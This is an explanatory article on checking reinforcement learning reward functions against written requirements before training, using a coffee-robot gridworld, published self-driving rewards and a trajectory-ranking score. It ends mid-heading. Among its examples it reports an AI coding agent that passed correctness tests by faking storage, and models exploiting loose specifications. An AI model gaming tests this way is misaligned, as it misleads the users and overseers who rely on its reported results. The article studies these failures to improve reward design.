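# Checking a training objective against its written requirements before training

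## Requirements, objectives and what can be checked before training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by reward. The system acts, a program scores what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that its later actions score higher. Engineers have used it to build champion Go and poker players, control data centre cooling and fine-tune language models. The people who set up the training usually start from requirements they could put in words, such as "deliver the coffee and don't break anything", but the learning algorithm works from a scoring rule. If the rule doesn't match the requirements, training can produce a system that scores well without meeting them.

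Some of these mismatches come to light only when a trained system misbehaves, but others can be found before training by reading the scoring rule closely, doing arithmetic with it or proving something about it. Practitioners don't usually check this early. Knox's 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners in which 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They trained a system, looked at what it did, changed the reward and trained again.

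### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the environment can be in), a set of actions, a starting state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less later rewards count than earlier ones.

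A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. Running a policy produces a trajectory, one complete course of events as a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ:

G = γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

When γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards, and the task is called "undiscounted". The same policy can produce different trajectories by chance, so the value of a policy is its average return. Training searches for policies with high value.

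Even specialists confuse reward with return. In an experiment that Knox describes, 83% of the experts chose rewards by ranking individual states from good to bad, and they reasoned poorly about what those rewards would add up to over a whole trajectory.

The objective is everything that determines what training maximises: the reward function, the way rewards add up, the discount factor and the rules for ending an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) defines an objective specification as anything that ranks the policies available in an environment. This is usually the reward function and the discount factor together, since neither determines the ranking alone. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is a response, and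 the reward comes from a grader, meaning the tests, program or second model that scores the output.

### A coffee errand as a plain reward

One example requirement is "bring coffee to the office and never step on a decoration". The setting comes from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), which uses a small grid with coffee, an office and decorations that break when stepped on, and writes the task as an automaton. A designer might instead write a simpler reward that gives +1 on delivery and −0.1 for each decoration stepped on, with the episode ending at delivery. Suppose the robot can take either a 6-step route that crosses a decoration at step 3 or a 20-step route that crosses none.

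| Course of events | Undiscounted return | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean route, delivery at step 20 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Shortcut, decoration at step 3, delivery at step 6 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 |
| Decoration at step 3, no delivery | −0.1 | −0.07 |

Undiscounted, the clean route wins by 1 to 0.9. With γ = 0.9 the shortcut earns 0.9⁶ − 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.46 and the clean route 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. The reward function is the same in both columns. The fourteen extra steps cost the clean route more than three quarters of its delivery reward, and the penalty for the decoration is far too small to make up for that. (Toro Icarte and colleagues leave the first step undiscounted, which gives 0.51 and 0.14. It divides every return by the same 0.9, so the ranking cannot change.)

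Raising γ doesn't necessarily help. The shortcut has the higher return for every γ between about 0.46 and 0.992. At the common setting of 0.99, it earns 0.84 and the clean route earns 0.82. The rule for ending an episode can cause a similar problem even without discounting. If the episode ran for 120 steps and the robot went back to its start after each delivery, the shortcut would earn 20 × 0.9 = 18 and the clean route would earn 6.

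A larger penalty can favour the clean route, but it still allows breakages to be traded against deliveries, which a requirement of "never" rules out. For these two routes at γ = 0.9, any penalty above about 0.56 gives the clean route the higher return. A penalty above 1 gives a negative return to every trajectory that breaks a decoration and then delivers, whatever the discount. But if the floor is slippery and the penalty is 2, an undiscounted route that always delivers and breaks one decoration on every fourth run has a value of 0.5, which is higher than the value of standing still.

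### From intention to running code

Five things stand between what somebody wants and what a learning algorithm maximises:

1. The intention, which is in people's heads.
2. The requirement, a written statement in ordinary language of what the trained system should and should not do.
3. The formal specification, which restates the requirement in a language with exact meaning. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences in time, the coffee requirement becomes "eventually delivered, and always not on a decoration".
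4. The objective.
5. The code that runs, including the labelling function, which decides whether a named fact such as "on a decoration" is true in a given state.

Designers often skip the formal specification and go from words straight to a reward. Either way, each link can break while the others hold.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the written requirements failed to capture what people intended. An AI coding agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version increased throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on the fly and storing nothing. Nobody had thought to write down that the store must keep the data users put in it. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing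 world, nobody can generally certify that requirements match intentions. People recognise bad behaviour more readily than they can state the rule against it, and they discover what they want by watching a system act. For example, a manager may see the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. A small grid is much easier, since one person could look through the sensible routes in an afternoon. Even so, the coffee sentence doesn't specify whether a robot with no clean route should deliver anyway or stay where it is.

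Errors also arise when a requirement is translated into a formal specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned reward when a verifier accepted its program as meeting a formal specification. Some specifications constrained the result too loosely. Another, for a task about the remaining area of a farm, exposed a helper function that already computed the answer. The model earned reward without writing the intended algorithm, and the verifier was correct that its programs met the specifications as written. The researchers inspected only five logged prompts at each checkpoint, which is enough to show that this happens but not how often.

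The coffee reward goes wrong when the specification is turned into an objective. The LTL formula treats deliveries at step 6 and step 20 the same, but a discounted sum values them differently. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that choosing better numbers cannot always remove this difference, even for requirements as simple as "reach the goal".

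In the running code, a labelling function might mistake a doormat for a decoration, or the learning algorithm might apply its own discount. Knox distinguishes the discount factor in the problem statement from the one inside the algorithm, which deep-learning papers usually set at 0.99 or lower. A reviewer could correctly approve the undiscounted coffee objective, and the robot could still learn the shortcut because of the algorithm's discount.

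*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) draws the boundaries more coarsely. It counts the environment and the training algorithm as part of the specification, and uses "misspecification" for any gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented. The finer chain lets us say which link failed. It ends before learning begins, so it does not cover whether the trained system adopts the objective as its goal. A system can fail to do so even when the objective is faithful, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes this failure from errors in the objective.

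Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. Here, verification checks that the objective matches the specification, and validation checks that the specification captures what people meant. Verification can end in a proof because the objective and the specification are both exact, whereas validation depends on somebody's judgement because it compares the specification with an intention.

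A proof also holds only for a model of the environment. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish the "evaluation gap", which a sound proof closes, from two others. The "requirement gap" is between the written requirements and the intention, and the "model gap" is between the assumed environment and the real one. For example, if the cleaners move the decorations every evening and the model leaves that out, the robot can still break things even though the proof is valid.

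### Three strengths of faithfulness

A mismatch is not automatically a defect. The test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is whether optimising the specified criterion can select behaviour that violates the intended requirements. "Faithful" can then mean at least three things, and even in the coffee office example, an objective can be faithful in one sense but not another.

The least demanding check is whether the objective satisfies a list of properties that ought to hold. With γ = 0.9, the coffee reward satisfies a reasonable-looking list: stepping on a decoration always lowers the return, delivering the coffee without breaking a decoration earns more than standing still, and standing still earns nothing. But the best policy under this reward breaks a decoration.

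A stronger condition is that the objective be optimality-preserving, meaning that every policy that is best by the objective is also best by the requirement. Alur and colleagues express this as the optimal policies of the new specification forming a subset of the optimal policies of the original one. The condition covers every optimal policy because policies can tie. If the decoration penalty is zero and the task is undiscounted, both routes return 1. Only one of these optimal policies is clean, and training may settle on the other. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) applies the same standard, counting a reward as misspecified if even one optimal policy leaves one of the user's expectations unmet.

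Without discounting, the original coffee reward is optimality-preserving in this office. Alur and colleagues require the property to hold for all transition probabilities, because these are not available to a learning algorithm in advance. The reward fails this stricter condition if, for example, the clean route runs through a lift that jams half the time with the robot inside. That route's value then drops to 0.5, below the shortcut's 0.9, even though it is the only route with any chance of meeting the requirement.

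The most demanding standard is that the objective ranks all policies as the requirement does. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an example of an objective that preserves the optimal policy but fails this standard. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true values of cleaning them are 1, 1.5 and 3, but the designer's reward is 1 for each. Cleaning all three rooms is best under both measures, but the designer's reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning only the kitchen (1), even though cleaning the kitchen has the higher true value (3 against 2.5). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state more generally that two reward functions that order all policies alike have the same optimal policies, but the converse does not hold.

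How an objective ranks policies below the best one matters because training often stops short of the optimum. Subramani and colleagues give this as a main reason for comparing objectives by their whole policy ordering. For example, a cleaning robot that only ever manages part of the house learns from how the objective ranks partial jobs against each other.

Full agreement is hard to get, though. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including those that randomise, any two reward functions put some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. They grant that this standard is conservative. A single reversed pair counts as a failure, even if no training run would come near either policy.

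A requirement in ordinary language seldom supplies a full ranking. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, distinguish three things a task might be: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories. In their grid-world example, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't rank walking into a fire against waiting at the start. The coffee requirement likewise doesn't rank breaking a decoration against bringing no coffee. Without discounting, the reward places the shortcut (0.9) above standing still (0), and nobody can call that right or wrong until the author says which failure is worse. If the author says that breaking a decoration is worse, then an objective that was optimality-preserving in this office fails a stated property. How much a property check establishes therefore depends on which properties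 someone wrote down, so it isn't simply the weakest kind of check.

### What counts as "before training"

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides an engineer's work into four steps: characterise the desired behaviour, write a reward function whose optimal policy corresponds to it, train, and evaluate the result. Checks before training belong between the second and third steps. They are possible because, as Knox points out, a reward function and a discount factor rank the policies in an environment, given where that environment starts, without any learning.

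Before training, a reviewer can read the code, prove a theorem about the objective, or score trajectories, whether recorded from an existing system or invented like the two coffee routes. If the model is small and its probabilities are known, a program can also solve it exactly and return the best policy. This policy follows from the model, whereas a trained policy also depends on which samples the learner happened to see.

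Researchers have also built distance measures between reward functions that require no trained policy, as in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies, so comparing the raw numbers would be misleading. The measures of Skalse and Abate give a distance of zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. However, these measures need a second, trusted reward function to compare against, and a written requirement doesn't provide one.

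A check before training cannot involve training a policy on the objective and watching what it does. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes a protocol for AI judges that score the safety of a language model's responses. The protocol first fixes the judge's questions, then runs the judge on responses that humans have already labelled, to learn in which direction it errs. Both steps count as checks before training. The next stage does not, because it trains a policy on the judge's scores to find out whether the policy exploits those errors.

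Scoring recorded runs can find real faults with little effort. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) studies agents that must follow written rules while doing office tasks, with a program that blocks forbidden changes to data. It recommends replaying runs of the untrained base model through that program to confirm that it blocks no change the user legitimately asked for. With the study's own rules, the replay found wrongful refusals in five tasks, one in travel, one in banking and three in a workspace setting. Training had used the rules unchanged, and 26 of the 71 training runs that appeared to succeed while breaking a rule were refusals of this kind.

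## Eight sanity checks on published rewards for self-driving cars

A reviewer needs a working system to replay recorded runs, but can score invented trajectories, like the two coffee routes, from the text of a reward function alone. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to research on self-driving cars, as part of a list of eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers, made up of every relevant one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from venues devoted to driving. They studied 10 of these in depth and asked the papers' authors for missing details. Five of the 10 used CARLA, a popular driving simulator.

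| Check | What counts as a failure | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome, and nobody has argued that this is harmless | The reward function |
| Preference order | Of two trajectories, the one that people agree is worse has the higher return | The reward function and two trajectories |
| Risk tolerance | A gamble outscores a safe option at odds that people would refuse | The reward function and three trajectories |
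| Learnable loophole | Unwanted behaviour raises the return | Originally, a trained policy to watch |
| Missing attribute | No term measures an outcome that people care about | The reward function and a list of outcomes |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | The reward function |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until a learner behaved well | The history of the design |
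| Incomplete description | The write-up omits the reward function, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode or the length of a time step | The write-up |

Failing any of the first four checks shows that the reward is flawed, while failing any of the last four suggests that it may be. Only the loophole check starts from a trained policy, and a reviewer can adapt it to work without one.

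### Paying for a way of driving

Reward shaping means adding reward for behaviour that tends to help, so that the learner gets feedback before it completes the task. Designers are tempted to use it for driving because most of the value of a trip comes at the end, which a policy seldom reaches early in training. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards contained shaping, and thought 2 more were arguable. Some terms rewarded the car for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Others penalised leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. These terms encourage habits that are reasonable in ordinary traffic but not in every situation. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

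The same objection could apply to any term in a reward. A penalty for using fuel, for example, could discourage the burst of acceleration that avoids a collision. Knox and colleagues answer that people actually pay for fuel, so a correctly weighted fuel penalty is outweighed by the risk of a collision, and the learner trades one off against the other as people would want. Being in the centre of the lane, by contrast, has no value of its own, so whatever the learner gives up for it is a loss.

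*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically that rewarding a means as if it were an end, even slightly, can lead to severe misalignment. This can happen in environments where the learner can't visit high-reward states often but can keep returning to states that are merely useful for reaching them. Driving may be such an environment, since a car reaches its destination once per trip but can stay in the centre of its lane at every step.

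Eight of the 10 papers studied in depth used shaping. None separated the shaping terms from the reward for the task itself, and none argued that the shaping left the best policies unchanged, although some kinds of shaping provably do. One paper, on a racing game, reported that shaping contributed to its cars' poor trajectories, because "the car will always try to remain in the track center".

Designers still write such terms. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026) rewards cars for staying near the centre of the road and for moving at 2.5 metres per second or more. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) analysed 200 reward functions that a language model wrote for a racing game, and found that terms for staying near the track's centre line were among the ten most common kinds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*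 (2025) warns that lane-centre terms, combined with safety terms, can make a car drive very slowly behind the vehicle in front.

### A crash halfway against a parked car

In the preference check, the reviewer picks two trajectories that everyone would rank the same way and compares their returns. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, assuming that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car. They summed rewards without discounting, as is usual for tasks that end, and estimated trip lengths and speeds where the papers gave none. One of the 10 tasks had no collisions, which left nine rewards to check.

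| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, from the paper that introduced CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| A roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA, following turn-by-turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| CARLA, with a planner under the learned policy | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| CARLA, matching a computed target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
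| Car-racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

(For the crowd task, the paper prints −515.71 as the crash return. That doesn't fit its own formula or its later results, so the table gives the value from the formula.)

Seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher return than the parked car. One of the seven, for a racing game, has no collision penalty, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should hold it to road safety standards. That exception does not apply to the other six. The original CARLA reward gives 1 per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 for total collision damage, which is the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The car has accumulated 500 by the time it ends up outside its lane, and the reward deducts only another 2 for that.

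The roundabout reward can also favor crashing over waiting. It deducts 0.1 for every tenth of a second that passes and 10 for a collision, which ends the episode. A parked car loses 50 by the time limit, so even a car that crashes in its first second scores higher. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case in which an obstacle blocks the way and driving into it can bring a smaller penalty than waiting behind it. Under the roundabout reward, waiting brings the larger penalty after about ten seconds.

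The same arithmetic applies to newer rewards. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision, and lets the car continue after a crash. A car that crashes once and then arrives therefore scores 0.25, more than the 0 it would get for never moving. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives up to 100 points for completing a route and deducts 1 for a collision, which ends the episode, so a car that crashes halfway along an otherwise clean drive scores 49. Both rewards are for simulated cars, and Jaeger and colleagues kept their penalty small on purpose.

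### How many kilometres per crash?

Two of the nine rewards passed. That isn't much of an achievement, because the test only rules out a certain crash, and real drivers decide about small risks. Utility theory provides a finer test. Suppose that trajectory A is worse than B, and B is worse than C. Then there is some probability p at which a rational person is indifferent between getting B for sure and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. A reward function has an indifference point as well, at the p that solves

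G(B) = p·G(C) + (1 − p)·G(A)

where G is the return. Knox and colleagues took A to be the crash, B the parked car and C a successful trip.

Take a reward of +1 per kilometre with a penalty of 10 for a crash, on a 10 km trip. Success returns 10, a halfway crash returns 5 − 10 = −5, and parking returns 0. The order is right, so this reward passes the preference test. The indifference point is where

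0 = 10p − 5(1 − p)

which gives p = 1/3, or one success for every two crashes. The successful trip covers 10 km and the two failed ones cover 5 km each. That makes 20 km and two crashes, or one crash per 10 km. Any policy that drives further than that between crashes has a higher return than leaving the car parked.

The 10 km comes from the penalty and has nothing to do with the length of the trip. Let r be the reward per kilometre and C the crash penalty. A car that drives N kilometres and crashes k times earns rN − kC in total. This is more than the 0 for parking exactly when

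N/k > C/r

so the break-even distance per crash is C/r, wherever on the route the crashes happen. Doubling the penalty doubles the distance. The general formula in the paper, (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length, reduces to the same thing for this reward.

Trip length affects the preference test, though. A car that always crashes halfway through a 10 km trip drives 5 km per crash, which is below the break-even distance, so the reward passes. On a 30 km trip it drives 15 km per crash and earns a return of 15 − 10 = 5, so the same reward fails. A pass on a short test route is therefore weak evidence that the reward would pass on longer ones.

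The two published rewards that passed have break-even distances of 1.02 km per crash in the crowd and 0.11 km at the intersection. Knox and colleagues compared these with estimates of police-reported crashes among American drivers. They took the rate for 16- and 17-year-olds, who have the most crashes per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of the same age. Even under the stricter of the two rewards, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would score higher by driving than by parking. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenagers'.

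The comparison is rough. Police reports miss minor bumps, the trip lengths of 40 and 20 metres are estimates, and an intersection is more dangerous than an average stretch of road. But these problems are far too small to explain a factor of 2,000. In the simple reward of +1 per kilometre, matching the drunk teenagers would require a penalty of about 2,000 instead of 10, and matching sober ones would require about 75,000.

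Discounting would usually make things worse, because it shrinks a crash penalty more than the progress that came before it. Knox calculates in the 2024 lecture that with γ = 0.99 and time steps of 0.1 seconds, an event 46 seconds away keeps 1% of its weight.

Knox and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty by expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms add up without arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1, a penalty of that size would put the break-even distance at 11.6 million km per death. People could debate whether that distance is acceptable more easily than they could debate a weight of −10 with no units.

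### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from driving?

Designers do have a reason to keep penalties small. Early in training, a car crashes constantly. If the penalty for a crash is 2,000, parking scores better than every other policy the learner has tried, and the learner may keep parking without gathering the experience it needs to improve. Jaeger and colleagues chose their penalty of 1 so that "the agent is not penalized for starting to drive" early in training.

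*DriveMind* (2025) provides some evidence for this worry. It describes a reward function that rewarded progress but had large safety penalties, and the resulting driving was comfortable but often too cautious. The paper also reports that learners whose rewards contained only penalties ended up driving at close to zero speed. This second result is weaker support and further from the case in dispute, because standing still is the best policy when progress earns no reward.

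Knox and colleagues reply that how strongly a penalty discourages driving depends on how well the car currently drives. A penalty that suits the car early in training is therefore too lenient once it is trained. They think the reward defines the task, so it shouldn't change with the learner's skill. They propose fixing the true penalty at a realistic level and helping the learner in other ways, such as starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to the true value as the driving improves. Once the penalty reaches that value, the best policies are again those of the true reward. They leave testing this to future work.

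The results of Jaeger and colleagues show that a reward can fail the parked-car test and still train a comparatively good driver. Their planner scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark, 42 points above Roach, an earlier planner with a more elaborate reward. Under their reward, a crash forfeits the rest of the route, so the highest return goes to a car that finishes without an infraction, which is also what the benchmark score measures. The reward is therefore optimality-preserving as long as a clean drive is possible. Its bad ranking of the other outcomes matters when a clean drive isn't possible, for example in a storm that would make a sensible person stay at home. Any car that can follow the rules for more than 1% of the route before crashing then gets a higher return by setting off than by staying parked.

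### Loopholes, with and without a trained policy

The loophole check began as a way to interpret a trained policy's behavior. The designer notices something odd and asks whether the reward encourages it. A typical example is a car that drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. Knox and colleagues found no loopholes this obvious in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already tuned them away.

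Jaeger and colleagues later found that a loophole in Roach's reward sometimes led the car to learn to wait at green lights. The reward function rewarded the car at every step for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car could wait through the green and go on receiving reward when the light turned red again.

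A more rigorous version of the check compares a trajectory containing the unwanted behaviour with a copy changed just enough to remove it. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. This comparison does not require a trained policy, but somebody has to think of the behaviour first.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a similar test on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two of the researchers, acting as raters, judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training as the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained policies on tasks that were supposed to reward walking and crawling. Anyone could have run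 those two scripts before training, although people might not think of them until they had seen a trained policy move unnaturally.

### Missing and redundant attributes

An outcome affects a reward only if one of the reward's terms measures it. A driving reward with no term for passenger comfort gives a smooth ride and a violently jerky one the same return. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications whose rewards have no comfort term. Leaving out a term can have worse consequences than discomfort. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

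To find such gaps, a reviewer can list the outcomes and then look for each one in the reward. Knox and colleagues suggest listing progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car.

A reward term for an outcome may not measure the right thing. The obvious measure of progress, the fraction of the route completed, gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

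Redundant attributes can penalise the same outcome twice. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the reward penalises crash damage to the car twice, and a reviewer who reads only the collision term will underestimate the total penalty. Deleting either term would also remove other penalties, since the collision term covers injuries and the repair term covers wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, damage to other property and damage to the car, and then dropping the last part.

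### Tuning by trial and error

For eight of the driving papers, the researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards. In all eight cases, they had started from a weighted sum and tuned its weights or terms by trial and error until the driving looked satisfactory.

A reward designed by trial and error may end up fitting one learner and one length of training, and produce different behaviour with others. Trial and error also biases comparisons between algorithms in favour of the one the designer used for tuning. Knox and colleagues accept it when the designer is tuning a separate shaping term, and when watching the system changes the designer's mind about what the task is.

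*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how serious the problem is, using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent must avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

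The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the actual task. When they changed the learner's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean identical rankings).

They then asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, to design a reward for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had already tried another reward that performed much better with at least one standard algorithm. All but one of the 30 added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward.

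The researchers computed the best policies directly and found that 53% of participants had submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in some layouts. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look sensible as a ranking of states.

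Rough arithmetic shows why. Drinking earns about 0.3 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent, by luck, doesn't get thirsty on the way. It earns 2.7 walking there, about 10 eating until thirst returns, and −9 walking back. That is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. A participant could have calculated this before training. The study covers only one toy task, so the percentages may not carry over to driving, where a designer has to set far more than four numbers.

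Language models now do much of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers 14 published methods. Most follow the same loop, in which a language model writes and revises the reward. One of them, CARD, also runs an automated preference check on each new reward before training on it, to see whether the reward ranks successful trajectories from earlier rounds above failed ones.

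### Checking by hand

Outsiders often lack the information to run these checks. Only one of the 10 driving papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, rules for ending an episode, and time step. These details can change the results. For example, with a deduction of 0.1 per step, a waiting car loses 1 unit of reward per second if steps last 100 milliseconds, but 0.25 per second if they last 400.

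Abouelazm and colleagues searched the literature in 2024 for ways to validate a driving reward and found only these eight checks, which they consider hard to apply. They think driving is so complex that it is impractical to determine by hand whether a reward encourages some unwanted behaviour, and they call for an automatic framework. Programs that generate dangerous traffic situations could be a first step towards one.

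Their criticism applies best to loopholes, where the reviewer has to search through everything a car might do. Comparing the reward for a crash with the reward for staying parked takes a few lines of arithmetic per paper, and it found a flaw in seven of nine published rewards. But this check covers only the trajectories that a reviewer thinks to write down.

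## Scoring pandemic, insulin and highway rewards against preferences

Comparing a crash with a parked car tests a reward on a single pair of trajectories. A reviewer with a longer ranked list can test every pair and combine the results into one number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose such a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. Computing it requires a person's ranking of some trajectories and the returns the objective gives them, but no training on that objective.

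### Counting pairs

For each pair of trajectories, the reviewer checks whether the one with the higher return is also the one the person prefers. Let P be the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that tie only in return, and Y₀ those that tie only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

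It runs from 1, when the rankings are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, it equals (P − Q)/(P + Q). The person doesn't have to compare every pair, and an entry in the list can be a gamble between trajectories.

Muslimani and colleagues give an example with four entries to rank. A safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. The fourth entry is a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash, so its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The reward's ranking and the human ranking agree on five of the six possible pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

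The discounted coffee reward can get the same score as the car's reward despite a much worse fault. With γ = 0.9, it ranks the shortcut across a decoration first, then the clean route, then standing still, and last breaking a decoration without delivering. Suppose the person who wrote the requirement likes the clean route best but would rather have coffee and a breakage than no coffee. The reward then disagrees with that person only about the order of the top two, and the score is again 0.67. But the car's reward ranks the right trajectory first, while the best policy under the coffee reward breaks a decoration on every trip.

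A reward can also score low while ranking the best trajectory first. If it reverses the other three, it agrees on three pairs and disagrees on three, so it scores 0. A high score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an objective to be optimality-preserving. Muslimani and colleagues want to measure the whole ranking because they care about systems that learn while in use, where performance during learning also matters. A reviewer who cares mainly about the optimum should look at which pairs disagree, especially near the top.

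### Does the score help people design rewards?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, using the grid with food and water. In an earlier experiment, more than half the participants had submitted faulty rewards for this grid. The practitioners studied 12 ranked trajectories and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the scores, and 95% when they saw both the scores and a plot of the rankings. Their average workload rating, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.2 to 2.0 with the scores and 1.8 with both the scores and the plot.

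The researchers took the ranking in this study from the task's own performance measure, which they also used to judge which agents were better. The result therefore shows that people can make good use of a correct ranking, but not that experts produce correct rankings. The researchers also didn't count the time it takes to make a ranking.

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. After each change to the weights, all participants saw the new returns for both clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

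Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. The participants who saw the score also reported a 30% lower workload. The others had all the returns and could have counted the disagreements themselves, so even doing this simple count for people seems to help. Participants who saw the score still adjusted the weights almost as often, 44 times on average compared with 50 for the others.

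This led Muslimani and colleagues to automate the tuning. They replaced the count with a smooth function so that a program could search for the reward that agrees best with the preferences. Agents trained on rewards learned this way from the 148 preferences landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on the game's standard reward.

Researchers also use the coefficient to compare learned rewards with a known one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) does this for a method that learns rewards from ratings such as "good" and "bad". The method's rewards generally agreed better with the environment's own reward than those from competing methods. In one comparison on six simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the method did at least as well as the competitors' agents on every task.

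### When the list leaves out the trajectory that matters

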